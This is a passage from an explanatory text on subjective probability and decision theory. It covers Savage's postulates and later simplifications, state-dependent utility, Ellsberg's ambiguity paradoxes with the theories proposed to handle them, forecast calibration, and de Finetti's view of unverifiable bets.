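The probability is unique, provided that each outcome has the same utility in every state. The utility is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

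The probability is also infinitely divisible, meaning that for any event and any fraction, some part of the event has exactly that fraction of its probability. For example, if the probability that Mars once had life is 0.3, there is an event with probability 0.1 in which Mars once had life and something else is also true, such as a series of coin tosses having a particular result.

Finally, the probability is *finitely additive*. The probabilities of finitely many events that do not overlap add up to the probability that one of them occurs, but this may fail for an infinite list of events. If someone has picked a whole number and you have no reason to favour any number over another, you might give each number a probability of zero, even though the probability that they picked some whole number is 1. Most mathematical work on probability rules this out by requiring *countable additivity*,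 which extends the sum to infinite lists that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage knew of no argument that a rational agent must satisfy that requirement, and he noted that many people find examples like the whole numbers natural.

The theorem does not determine which probability an agent should have, and Savage doubted that two agents who disagree about Mars could reach agreement by reasoning alone.

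### Anscombe and Aumann's shorter route

In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler derivation that reintroduces known probabilities. In each state, their acts give a lottery with stated probabilities instead of an outcome, as if the winner of a horse race determined which roulette wheel the agent got to play.

The advantage is that we can mix acts state by state, as HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains. For example, one act gives $100 if Mars had life, and another gives $100 if it did not. An equal mixture of the two gives an even chance of $100 in both states. Anscombe and Aumann can then apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms directly to acts, including independence:

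f ≽ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h, for any α above 0 and up to 1.

They also require that the agent strictly prefer some act to another, and that an act be at least as good as another if it gives at least as good a lottery in every state. If the agent likes the ticket exactly as much as a known 0.3 chance of $100, its probability for life on Mars is 0.3. Two states are enough because the roulette wheel provides the fine divisions that Savage needed P6 to get.

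MIT OpenCourseWare finds Anscombe and Aumann's model convenient but sees two drawbacks. It offers little insight into how an agent should think about its beliefs, and many decisions don't involve a rich enough set of events with known probabilities to measure the probabilities of the others. Savage's defence of P6 also uses a coin, but he can treat the coin as one more thing the agent is uncertain about and find out from its choices whether it considers the sequences of tosses equally likely. Anscombe and Aumann write the chances into the description of the act, so they have to assume that the agent believes them.

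### Abdellaoui and Wakker's simplification

Abdellaoui and Wakker keep Savage's framework but shorten the proof. They argue that Savage took a detour by turning uncertain acts into lotteries so that he could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. That theorem assumes that every probability between 0 and 1 is available, so Savage needed a postulate strong enough to provide them all.

They replace P6 with two weaker conditions, both of which follow from Savage's postulates. The first, an *Archimedean* condition, is that there is no infinite sequence of disjoint, equally likely, non-null events. The second is *solvability*. Suppose an act is worse than g, but improving its outcome from y to x throughout an event E would make it better than g. Then there must be some part of E where making only that improvement would make the act exactly as good as g.

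Abdellaoui and Wakker measure probabilities using a small event as the unit. They divide the states into as many disjoint events of that same likelihood as possible, leaving a remainder less likely than one unit. Counting how many units it takes to match another event's likelihood gives upper and lower bounds on that event's probability, and the bounds converge as the unit is made less likely.

We then find utilities by applying the substitutions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof directly to events. Suppose an act gives $400 if Mars had life, and the buyer values $400 as much as a 0.6 chance of $1,000. We can split the event that Mars had life into two parts, one with 0.6 of its probability, and replace the $400 with $1,000 on that part and nothing on the other. By P2, the buyer is indifferent to this exchange whatever the act gives if Mars had no life. Similar exchanges on every other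 event complete the proof as before.

The result covers only acts with finitely many outcomes, so it does not need P7 or imply that utility is bounded. It also covers some cases that Savage's theorem excludes. For example, the 1,024 coin sequences can be the only states if they are equally likely and the agent distinguishes only between winning and losing. If a third outcome ranks between those two, solvability fails, because the agent may need to divide a single sequence and cannot.

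## What Savage's theorem assumes about outcomes

Savage's theorem is about an agent that has ranked every act, and an act is *any* assignment of outcomes to states. Nobody could perform most of them. For the cook with the sixth egg, Savage listed three acts, two states and six outcomes:

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
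| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to assign these outcomes to the two states, so the cook must rank 36 acts, only three of which are available to her. One of the other 33 gives her a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

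### Constant acts

A constant act yields the same outcome in every state. Savage compares outcomes by comparing their constant acts, so his proof needs a constant act for every outcome. Gaifman and Liu (2017) point out in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that Savage never stated this assumption explicitly.

The assumption is harmless for money, since someone can receive $100 in almost any state. But if the outcome is enjoying a picnic in the sun, the corresponding constant act provides the same sunny picnic even when it rains all day. Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveller who chooses the plane over the train and finds that the airline has cancelled the flight. The traveller cannot arrive by plane at noon in that state, but must still rank an act that produces this outcome there. Gaifman and Liu accept that people can imagine miracles, but they object that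 the agent has to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside ordinary possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result.

The more an outcome's description includes of what the agent cares about, the fewer states it is compatible with. Coarser descriptions would avoid impossible combinations of outcome and state, since a picnicker can own a bathing suit wherever the picnic turns out to be. But to preserve P3, Savage made the outcome the swim itself, so the constant act has her swimming with her friends even when the picnic is nowhere near water.

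Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent prefers one to the other and every act has finitely many outcomes. They think this covers every practical decision. Their agent must still rank any combination of two acts that follows one if an event occurs and the other if it does not. The cook's three options combine into nine acts, including "break the egg into the bowl if it is good and throw it away if it is rotten". She can't carry out that plan without knowing whether the egg is good, but each outcome could occur in the state the plan assigns it to.

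### Aumann's letter

Another problem arises when an outcome is possible in every state but matters more to the agent in some states than in others. Robert Aumann raised it in a 1971 letter to Savage (Aumann, 1987), using the example of a man betting on whether his wife will survive an illness. Baccelli (2015) develops the example in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she would like his honest opinion of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets to find out what he believes.

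Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and that he would become more cautious about money if she died. A prize of x dollars has a utility of x for him if she lives and √x if she dies. We offer him a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if she dies, and the other pays if she lives and a one-in-five draw also comes up, which has a probability of 0.1. For a $100 prize he prefers the bet on her living, which has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 0.5 × √100 = 5 for the bet on her dying. For a $9 prize he prefers the bet on her dying, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, compared with 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His preference between the bets depends on the size of the prize, which violates P4 even though his beliefs are definite.

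Or suppose that he would give up all worldly goods if she died, so that more money would then make him worse off. He violates P3 and would rather bet on an impossible event than on her death. Baccelli writes that this husband violates no other postulate, but he also violates P7. Suppose he gives her a two-thirds chance of surviving, and x dollars have a utility of −x for him if she dies. He then prefers $100 if she lives and nothing if she dies to $100 in either case. Yet he likes a certain $100 at least as much as getting either outcome of the first act for certain. This fits Hartmann's proof that the other postulates imply P3.

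Savage replied that the outcomes in such cases are misdescribed. Mr Smith stands to get either "$50 and she has survived" or "$50 and she has died", and once we distinguish these, it is no surprise that he values them differently. This is a sensible description of his situation, but the theorem then requires a constant act for "$50 and she has survived", which gives him a living wife even in the state in which the operation kills her. The reply avoids a failure of P3 or P4 but requires acts as impossible as the cook's omelette. Baccelli also objects that Savage's answer rules out in advance any case in which the worth of money depends on the state, though economists who study insurance routinely assume such cases.

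### One half or two-thirds

At least the cautious husband's bets reveal that something is wrong. Suppose instead that without his wife Mr Smith would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, so that a dollar is worth 1 to him if she lives and ½ if she dies. He still thinks that her chance is one half. An act that gives him x dollars if she lives and y dollars if she dies has an expected utility of

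½ × x + ½ × ½y = ¾ × (⅔x + ⅓y).

Multiplying every act's value by ¾ does not change their order. So he chooses exactly like a man who gives her a two-thirds chance and values a dollar the same either way. Both men find $30 if she lives exactly as good as $20 for certain. Many other combinations fit too:

| Probability that she lives | Worth of a dollar if she lives | Worth of a dollar if she dies | Probability × worth, living to dying |
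|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 to 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 9/10 | 1 | 4½ | 2 to 1 |

The agent's preferences stay the same if we multiply the probability of any state by a positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

This husband satisfies all of Savage's postulates. He prefers more money to less whether his wife lives or dies, as P3 requires, and the size of the prize never changes which event he would rather bet on, as P4 requires. Savage's method therefore assigns him a probability of two-thirds that she survives. That is the only probability that fits his choices if a dollar is worth the same to him in both states, but neither postulate requires this, and no bet could show it. If Mrs Smith relies on the result, she will think her husband is more optimistic about the operation than he is.

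If her death would devastate him so much that no prize could matter to him, her death is a null event, and Savage's method gives it a probability of zero. According to Baccelli, preferences alone establish nothing about belief except that any event that is not null has a probability above zero.

The natural defence of assuming that money is worth the same in every state is that this is the simplest assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that when someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the best explanation is that their beliefs and desires match the expected-utility representation. Baccelli replies that simplicity is a good reason to accept a convenient approximation that fits the data slightly worse, but here the rival descriptions fit equally well. Knowing that Mr Smith loves his wife also gives us a reason to doubt the simpler description.

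### What betting can reveal

Edi Karni has long raised this problem, and in *Savage's Subjective Expected Utility Model* (Karni, 2018) he criticizes treating Savage's probabilities as a representation of what people believe. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that assuming the same utilities in every state makes the theory much less general. The survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory* similarly concludes that when the results of choices depend on nature alone, observing those choices does not identify the chooser's probabilities. It suggests asking about hypothetical preferences as well.

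Karni and David Schmeidler worked out a way to do this, which Baccelli explains. We ask Mr Smith to rank lotteries whose prizes include his wife's fate, with all the probabilities stated. For example:

- an even chance of "she lives and I get $50" or "she dies and I get nothing"
- an even chance of "she lives and I get nothing" or "she dies and I get $100"

If he adopts the stated chances and likes the two equally, a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives as if she dies. Together with his ordinary bets, that implies he gives her a probability of one half of living.

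But both lotteries give her the same chance of survival, so the old problem returns. He might like them equally because he values money equally in both cases and has not adopted the stated even chance. Karni and Schmeidler therefore also need him to compare lotteries with *different* chances of survival, such as "she lives and I get $100" for certain and "she dies and I get nothing" for certain. He can say which he prefers, but he could never choose between them, because a person chooses with one set of beliefs and here he would have to be sure both that she will live and that she will die.

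Jacques Drèze turned to cases in which the agent can influence the event. An archer who will win $100 if he misses a target may miss on purpose, so his choices reflect what he can bring about as well as what he expects. Drèze's approach requires a different formal theory from Savage's, and it does not help when the agent has no influence, as with an operation that someone else performs or the history of Mars.

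Robert Nau draws the more radical conclusion that we should not expect to separate belief from the value of money. Bets reveal the products in the last column of the table, which mix the two. On his view, de Finetti's betting rates exist, but no number measures pure belief. Baccelli cites Nau for a detailed defence of the claim that the products in the table are enough to predict much of economic behaviour. They are also enough for Mr Smith to choose his own bets, but Mrs Smith needs his belief on its own, because she wants his opinion as a surgeon and has her own view of what her life is worth.

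### Small worlds

Savage did not expect anyone to describe the world completely. He called the complete description the *grand world* and a simplified one, made for a particular decision, a *small world*. *A Note on States and Acts* describes a systematic way to build a small world by listing the relevant actions and outcomes and letting each state specify what every action would lead to. Suppose the actions are owning a firm and not owning it, and the outcomes are $100 and nothing. There are then four states: both actions pay $100, neither does, only owning does, or only not owning does. Adding a third outcome would make nine. The states therefore depend on which actions and outcomes the agent considers relevant. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* models an agent that makes a new small world from the events that seem relevant in each situation.

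An outcome in a small world is still uncertain in the grand world. "Winning $100" has different consequences depending on prices, the winner's health and everything else the description omits. If any of these factors is connected with the event in the bet, refining the description can change the event's probability.

Suppose again that somebody will announce the truth about Mars in a year and that the issuer will pay every prize that day. An agent gives life a probability of 0.3 and cares only about expected money. This time the prize is a share in a company that builds Mars probes, and the share will be worth $200 if there was life and $100 if there was not. A bet that pays a share if there was life is worth 0.3 × $200 = $60 to her, and a share for certain is worth 0.3 × $200 + 0.7 × $100 = $130. She therefore likes the bet on life as much as a 60/130 chance of a share. In the comparison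 with ten coin tosses, she prefers the bet on life when 472 of the 1,024 sequences win a share, and prefers the coin tosses when 473 do. In a small world whose outcomes are numbers of shares, her probability for life on Mars appears to be 0.46.

Her bets for shares satisfy P3 and P4, so the problem appears only when the description includes both kinds of prize. Offered a choice between betting on life and betting on 400 of the sequences, she picks the coin if the prize is $100 and life if the prize is a share, which violates P4. Savage knew that a small world could satisfy his postulates and still give different probabilities from the grand world, and he admitted that he had no practical test for this. Describing the prizes in dollars gives a probability of 0.3, but that is her real degree of belief only if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not there was life, and a finer description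 might show that it is not.

### The Mars ticket as an act

For the original ticket, the important refinement is whether anyone ever establishes that Mars had life. It separates two acts that the wording of the ticket runs together:

| Act | Life, and somebody establishes it | Life, but nobody ever establishes it | No life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket as worded | gain $75 | gain $75 | lose $25 |
| Ticket that pays on evidence | gain $75 | lose $25 | lose $25 |

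The first act is well defined on paper. It is less absurd than an omelette made with a rotten egg, because $100 could reach the buyer in any of the three states. But no issuer can pay her in the middle state and not in the last, because the evidence might be the same in both. In this respect the ticket is like the cook's plan to use the egg only if it is good. Gaifman and Liu's repair does not exclude the ticket, since their agent must rank any combination of "$100 whatever happens" and "nothing whatever happens", and the ticket is one such combination.

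On the *behaviourist* reading common among economists, to say what someone prefers is to say what she would choose. It is then hard to see what it could mean to prefer the ticket as worded to $100 on 300 of the coin sequences. Nobody can offer her the ticket as worded, and whatever an issuer sold her under that name would really be the ticket that pays on evidence. If an infallible oracle were going to announce the truth, she would be ranking a different act, because the truth would always be established and the middle state, which made the ticket unusual, would disappear.

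On the *mentalist* reading, a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another, and a person can make it without expecting a payout. Gaifman and Liu describe the cook's choice in this way. She forms a preference by considering how likely the egg is to be good and how much she would mind washing a saucer, rather than by consulting a ranking of acts in her head. Someone who believes in past life on Mars to degree 0.3 can likewise judge that the ticket, as worded, is better than a bet that pays $100 on 300 of the sequences, which has a probability of about 0.293 of winning.

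This reading gives up part of what Savage's derivation seemed to offer, because if she worked out the preference from her 0.3, the 0.3 can't also come from the preference. Gaifman and Liu think the theorem can still justify using probabilities and utilities, because a ranking is simpler than a set of numbers and we may be able to defend the axioms directly as requirements of reason. But when nobody can perform the acts, her answers are hard to check, and she loses nothing by giving careless or inconsistent ones.

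The behaviourist cannot dismiss only the Mars ticket, however. Baccelli concludes that we must either stop trying to identify beliefs or allow preferences that go beyond choices. If a preference has no content unless somebody could act on it, then there is no fact about whether Mr Smith gives his wife a one in two or a two in three chance of surviving the operation, because his bets do not settle it. This would be so even though he is a surgeon and she could ask him. Nau is willing to do without a pure measure of belief. But anyone who thinks Mr Smith has an opinion about the operation beyond his bets already accepts that there can be facts about belief that no choice would reveal, and has no general reason to deny such facts about Mars.

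## Ellsberg's urns and choice with unknown probabilities

Unlike Mr Smith's bets, which fit many different probabilities, some people's bets fit none, even when the prize is ordinary money and everyone will see the outcome. Frank Knight suggested something similar in 1921. He thought numerical probabilities did not apply when someone has no statistics on similar events and no way to calculate the chances, or when the event is in some important sense unique. Savage's theorem seems to turn all of what Knight called uncertainty into risk, because an agent that satisfies the postulates has a probability for every event, however unusual.

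In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg gave Knight's claim a precise meaning. An agent has no probability for an event if its bets on that event violate the postulates and it stands by those bets on reflection. Knight himself wrote that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would, if forced to bet, have to act as if the two colours were equally likely. Ellsberg asked people about such urns and found that many of them do not act this way.

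### Four bets on one urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that the bettor doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball and show it to her. She chooses between the first two bets, and then between the last two:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
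| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose "red" from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second. Both have a known chance of winning, one-third for "red" and two-thirds for "black or yellow". The chance for "black" could be anything from 0 to two-thirds, and the chance for "red or yellow" anything from one-third to 1.

No set of probabilities fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the bettor's probabilities for red, black and yellow. If she prefers "red" to "black", then r > b. If she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then b + y > r + y, so b > r. Her attitude to money cannot explain these choices, because all four bets offer the same two prizes. The table has the same layout as the bets on three horses, and her choices violate the sure-thing principle in the way described there.

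Avoiding the worst prize doesn't explain her choices either. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so a rule that looked only at the best and worst prizes would leave her indifferent. Ellsberg concluded that people also respond to the quality of their information about the chances. He called this issue of quality *ambiguity*, and thought it depended on how much information someone has, how reliable it is and whether the sources agree. A new president's performance can therefore be highly ambiguous even when there is plenty to read about it, if the sources are unreliable or disagree.

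Ellsberg's other example has two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and urn II holds exactly 50 of each. Most people he asked did not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for both colours they preferred to draw from urn II. If they thought each colour more likely in urn II, their probabilities for red and black in urn I would add up to less than 1. Seeing a small sample from urn I with equal numbers of red and black made them only somewhat less reluctant to bet on that urn.

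Ellsberg collected these answers informally, many from experts. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey violated them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty. Savage had corrected his choices in Allais's problem, but when Ellsberg last tested him on the urns, he kept choices that violated his own axioms. This is a problem for anyone who defends the axioms by saying that thoughtful people correct their violations.

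In controlled experiments on the three-colour urn, most subjects have generally chosen as Ellsberg predicted when they could win money. When they could lose money, the results have been less consistent, and in some experiments most subjects preferred the bet with unknown probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) nevertheless consider *ambiguity aversion*, the preference for known probabilities, ubiquitous outside the laboratory too.

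A bettor who may choose her own colour can remove the ambiguity in urn I by tossing a fair coin to pick it. If a share q of the balls is red, her chance of winning is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, the same as in urn II. Ellsberg knew of experiments by Raiffa in which students could do this, and he worded his own questions to exclude it. But the coin may not reassure everyone, because once it has landed on red, the bettor holds a bet on red from urn I, with the same unknown chance of winning as before.

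### Three theories that allow these choices

The most popular theory of ambiguity aversion is *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. The agent has a set C of probabilities that it takes seriously. It calculates an act's expected utility under each one and judges the act by the lowest result:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P.

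We can give $100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, so that the value of each bet is its lowest chance of winning:

| Bet | Value if 0 to 60 balls may be black | Value if 15 to 45 balls may be black |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both columns reproduce the popular choices. An agent that considers every proportion possible would pay nothing for the bet on black, which seems too cautious. The narrower range makes the agent less cautious.

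Gilboa and Schmeidler worked with Anscombe and Aumann's acts, which give a lottery in each state. They kept the independence axiom only for mixtures with an act that gives the same lottery in every state. They also assumed that an agent indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, a coin toss between a bet on black and a bet on yellow has a one-third chance of winning whatever the proportion of black to yellow balls. Under the wider range, each bet alone is worth 0 and the coin toss is worth one-third. Expected utility would give all three the same value.

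Schmeidler's own theory, *Choquet expected utility*, also appeared in 1989. It replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up as probabilities do. Suppose the weight is 1/3 for red, 1/6 for black, 1/6 for yellow, 1/2 for "red or yellow", 1/2 for "red or black" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The separate weights for black and yellow sum to 1/3, which is 1/3 less than the weight for "black or yellow". This gap reflects the agent's ignorance of the proportion of black to yellow. A bet with one prize is worth the weight of winning it, so these weights give the same values as the right-hand column above.

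For acts with more prizes, we start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each improvement multiplied by its weight, as in Buchak's theory. Buchak calculates each weight from a probability, whereas Schmeidler assigns it directly to the event. If an act gives a utility of 2 on black, 1 on red and 0 on yellow, its value is ½ × 1 + ⅙ × 1 = ⅔. Maxmin with 15 to 45 black balls gives the same value. Unlike maxmin, Schmeidler's weights can also describe an agent that likes ambiguity. If black and yellow each had a weight of 1/2, the agent would prefer "black" to "red".

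Truman Bewley proposed giving up completeness instead. His agent also has a set of probabilities, but prefers one act to another only if the first has a higher expected utility under *every* probability in the set. The agent cannot rank "red" against "black", because black is the better bet if more than 30 balls are black and the worse one if fewer are. It cannot rank the other pair either, for the same reason. It may make Ellsberg's choices, but the theory does not predict that it will. Unlike the other two theories, Bewley's satisfies the sure-thing principle wherever the agent has preferences, because adding $100 on yellow to both bets does not change which is better under any given probability.

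To determine what such an agent will do, Bewley added *inertia*, the assumption that the agent keeps what it has unless an alternative is better under every probability in the set. Suppose the issuer of the Mars ticket is sure to learn the truth and honour the bet. For an agent that cares only about expected money and considers probabilities from 0.2 to 0.4, the ticket has an expected payout between $20 and $40, so neither a maxmin agent nor Bewley's agent will buy it for $25. If the agent already owns the ticket, a maxmin agent will sell it for $25 because it values the ticket at $20, but Bewley's agent will keep it because $25 is not better than the ticket under every probability.

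### Does rationality require a precise probability?

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that it is irrational to choose a probability arbitrarily and then insist on it. In their example, a university advertises a talk on "Cydophines and Abordites", and you are asked for the probability that all cydophines are abordites without knowing what either word means. With no information about either class, you could get one half by giving equal probabilities to true and false, or one quarter by giving equal probabilities to the four ways in which the two classes might be related.

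Gilboa and colleagues accept that Savage's axioms are attractive as standards of consistency, but consistency is only part of rationality. A person who gives zero probability to the claim that smoking is dangerous can satisfy every axiom and keep that belief whatever the evidence. Beliefs must also fit the data, and Gilboa and colleagues want them to have some positive justification. An agent with no grounds for any particular probability then has to choose between violating an axiom and acting on a probability it cannot justify.

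Their most serious example is a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates. If the best decision depends on which rates the official assumes, the official will find it hard to defend that decision to a bereaved parent by citing a number chosen only to satisfy Savage's axioms. Gilboa and colleagues suggest either following a default, such as common medical practice, or preparing for the worst case. They admit that defaults encourage status quo bias and that the worst-case rule violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational.

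A defender of Savage can answer that the official must decide anyway, and can act on 0.3 without claiming to have evidence for it. The alternatives also need justification. Someone has to choose the default, and the worst case for the vaccine depends on which death rates the official is willing to consider. If the evidence doesn't support exactly 0.3, it may not support exactly 0.2 and 0.4 as the ends of a range either. But a rough range often takes less evidence to defend than a precise number, and sometimes every probability in the range favours the same decision.

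Gilboa and colleagues also question how far the sure-thing principle applies to the two urns. To show that preferring urn II violates it, we have to describe states by the colours of two balls, one from each urn, and use the event "the two balls differ in colour". The bettor draws from only one urn, so she never learns whether that event occurred. In the three-colour urn, the corresponding event is "yellow", which she can check. Most important decisions resemble the two urns in this respect. Someone who starts a business in one industry never learns how a business in another would have done. This makes violating the principle less embarrassing, but not obviously rational. An experimenter could draw from both urns and show her both balls, and her preference for urn II probably would not depend on that.

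### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because each bet involves a single decision. Their examples use the same kind of urn. Suppose a maxmin agent thinks the urn could hold any number of black balls from 0 to 60, and has a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. She may add either red or black as a second winning color. She plans to add black, because she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

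Before she chooses, somebody offers to tell her for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins whatever she adds. If it is not, and the urn contains n black balls, the chance of red is now

30 ÷ (30 + n),

which is 1 if n = 0 and one-third if n = 60. The chance of black goes from 0 to two-thirds. Her worst case is therefore one-third with red and 0 with black, so she adds red. If she hears the answer she ends up with "red or yellow", and if she doesn't she gets "black or yellow". She can respond to this in three ways:

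- *She foresees the switch.* She refuses the free information. If her utility is proportional to money, she values the two tickets at $33.33 and $66.67, and would pay up to the difference not to hear whether the ball is yellow.
- *She fails to foresee it.* Suppose she can have the "red or yellow" ticket for nothing, or pay $1 for a ticket on yellow to which she can add a colour after hearing the answer. She pays, planning to add black. If she hears that the ball is not yellow, she adds red, and her ticket pays exactly what the free one would have paid.
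- *She sticks to her plan.* Suppose now that the $100 for yellow is an optional extra costing $30. She buys it, because "black or yellow" less $30 is worth $36.67 to her and "red" is worth $33.33. If the ball is not yellow, she guesses black. Had the extra cost $40, she would have declined it and guessed red. In both cases, when she guesses she knows only that the ball is red or black, and a correct guess wins $100. Her guess depends on money she has already spent or saved.

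An agent with one probability for each colour has none of these problems. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it divides its probabilities for red and black by the same number, so whichever was larger remains larger.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent refuses the information because hearing it would stop her from carrying out her plan, not because she dislikes information as such. If she could commit in advance to adding black, hearing the answer would do her no harm. In a modified example, she must choose without information between "red or yellow" and "black" alone. The information is now valuable, because if someone first tells her whether the ball is yellow, she can choose yellow when it is and black when it isn't, which amounts to the better ticket "black or yellow". But she knows that on hearing "not yellow" she would choose red, so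 she would end up with "red or yellow", which she could have had anyway. Her inability to commit exactly cancels the gain from the information.

Siniscalchi argues more generally that a theory of ambiguity can fully satisfy any two of three properties, but not all three: choices depend only on what is still ahead, agents always carry out their original plans, and the theory allows every kind of attitude to ambiguity. He drops the requirement that agents carry out their plans and assumes that they foresee their own changes of mind. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead let the agent revise her set of probabilities in whatever way preserves the plan. In the $30 example, she would discard every proportion with fewer than 15 black balls before updating. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this absurd, because she has learned nothing that rules those proportions out. Siniscalchi has misgivings too,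 but points out that the purpose of this approach is to let the past affect her choice. He agrees with the critics that an agent who fails to foresee the switch is irrational.

The dispute is partly about whether the agent should be embarrassed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a smoker who throws away his cigarettes, but say that she can change how she thinks about the urn, whereas he cannot reason away his craving. Siniscalchi answers that if she has reconsidered her preferences and kept them, her critics are the ones who should be embarrassed. A trickster could charge her for not telling her whether the ball is yellow, but as with Buchak's agent, that will persuade only people who already think that nothing but the future should matter to a choice. Still, the case for her is weaker than Savage's late change of mind suggests, because people usually judge Ellsberg's urns as single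 bets and may not have considered that the same attitude would lead them to pay to avoid information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the choices come from a habit of wariness that makes sense in ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged them. People then carry the habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the odds. If they are right, ambiguity aversion is sensible when a stranger is selling Mars tickets but mistaken when drawing from an urn that nobody has rigged. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that theories of ambiguity aversion fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He proposes that agents should aim for robust choices, and argues that doing so can legitimately break the usual rules of consistency between choices.

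### What could show a probability to be wrong?

If someone opens the urn and counts 20 black balls, the chance of drawing black was 20/90. A bettor who gave black a probability of one-third was wrong about the proportion, but she may have been reasonable given what she knew. Bets on elections or the history of Mars have no such proportion to count.

Pawitan and Lee imagine a man called John who gives Donald Trump's re-election in 2024 a probability of 0.25. Trump won, which would have refuted John only if he had said 0. The result is weak evidence in favour of somebody who said 0.6. An observer who trusted both equally beforehand should now favour that person over John by 0.6 to 0.25, or 2.4 to 1.

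We can criticise John's number in other ways if it is incoherent with his other probabilities or if he ignored polls he had seen. Otherwise, the usual test is to look at many of his forecasts together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the events to which he gives a probability of 0.3, about 30 per cent happen, and similarly for every other number he uses.

Checking calibration can reveal a bad forecaster if there are enough cases. Suppose he gives 0.3 to each of 100 unrelated events. If every forecast is correct, we should expect about 30 to happen, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. If 50 happen, something is almost certainly wrong with his forecasts. With only ten events, five or more would happen about 15 per cent of the time even if every forecast were correct. Related events provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If he forecasts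 ten local results that all depend on one national swing, he may be right about all of them or wrong about all of them.

A good calibration record doesn't show that a forecaster knows much. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in some town. One forecaster says 0.3 every day. Another says 0.9 on a quarter of days, and it rains on 90 per cent of them. He says 0.1 on the rest, and it rains on 10 per cent of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. De Finetti's squared-error penalty averages 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster who chooses his numbers partly at random can be almost sure of good calibration in the long run, whatever sequence of events occurs and however little he understands it.

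Probability ranges can be tested in a similar way. If an agent says "0.2 to 0.4" about many events, between 20 and 40 per cent of them should happen. An agent that always says "0 to 1" will always pass this test, so a useful range must be narrow as well as accurate.

Calibration is also a property of a group of forecasts, so errors in the individual forecasts can cancel out. If a forecaster gives 0.3 to every event when he should give 0.1 to half of them and 0.5 to the other half, about 30 per cent will still happen. His record supports his next forecast only to the extent that the next event resembles the earlier ones. An excellent record on elections gives us some reason to trust his number for the next election, but very little reason to trust his 0.3 for life on Mars.

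## Bets that may never be settled

Checking a forecaster's calibration requires finding out how the events turned out. De Finetti went further and refused to give a probability to any event that nobody could verify. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti’s notion of event*, quote his requirement that the circumstances that would verify or disprove an event "have been fixed in advance". The Mars ticket fails this requirement because its terms mention only what happened on Mars, not what anyone would have to find there.

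### Why some prices cost nothing

The usual explanation for de Finetti's restriction is positivism, which was in fashion when he developed his view and tied the meaning of a statement to the observations that could test it. Berkovitz argues that the restriction also follows from de Finetti's view of probabilities as instruments for managing uncertainty. De Finetti explained coherence by the fact that an agent with incoherent betting quotients can lose money whatever happens, but the agent loses money only if the bets are eventually settled.

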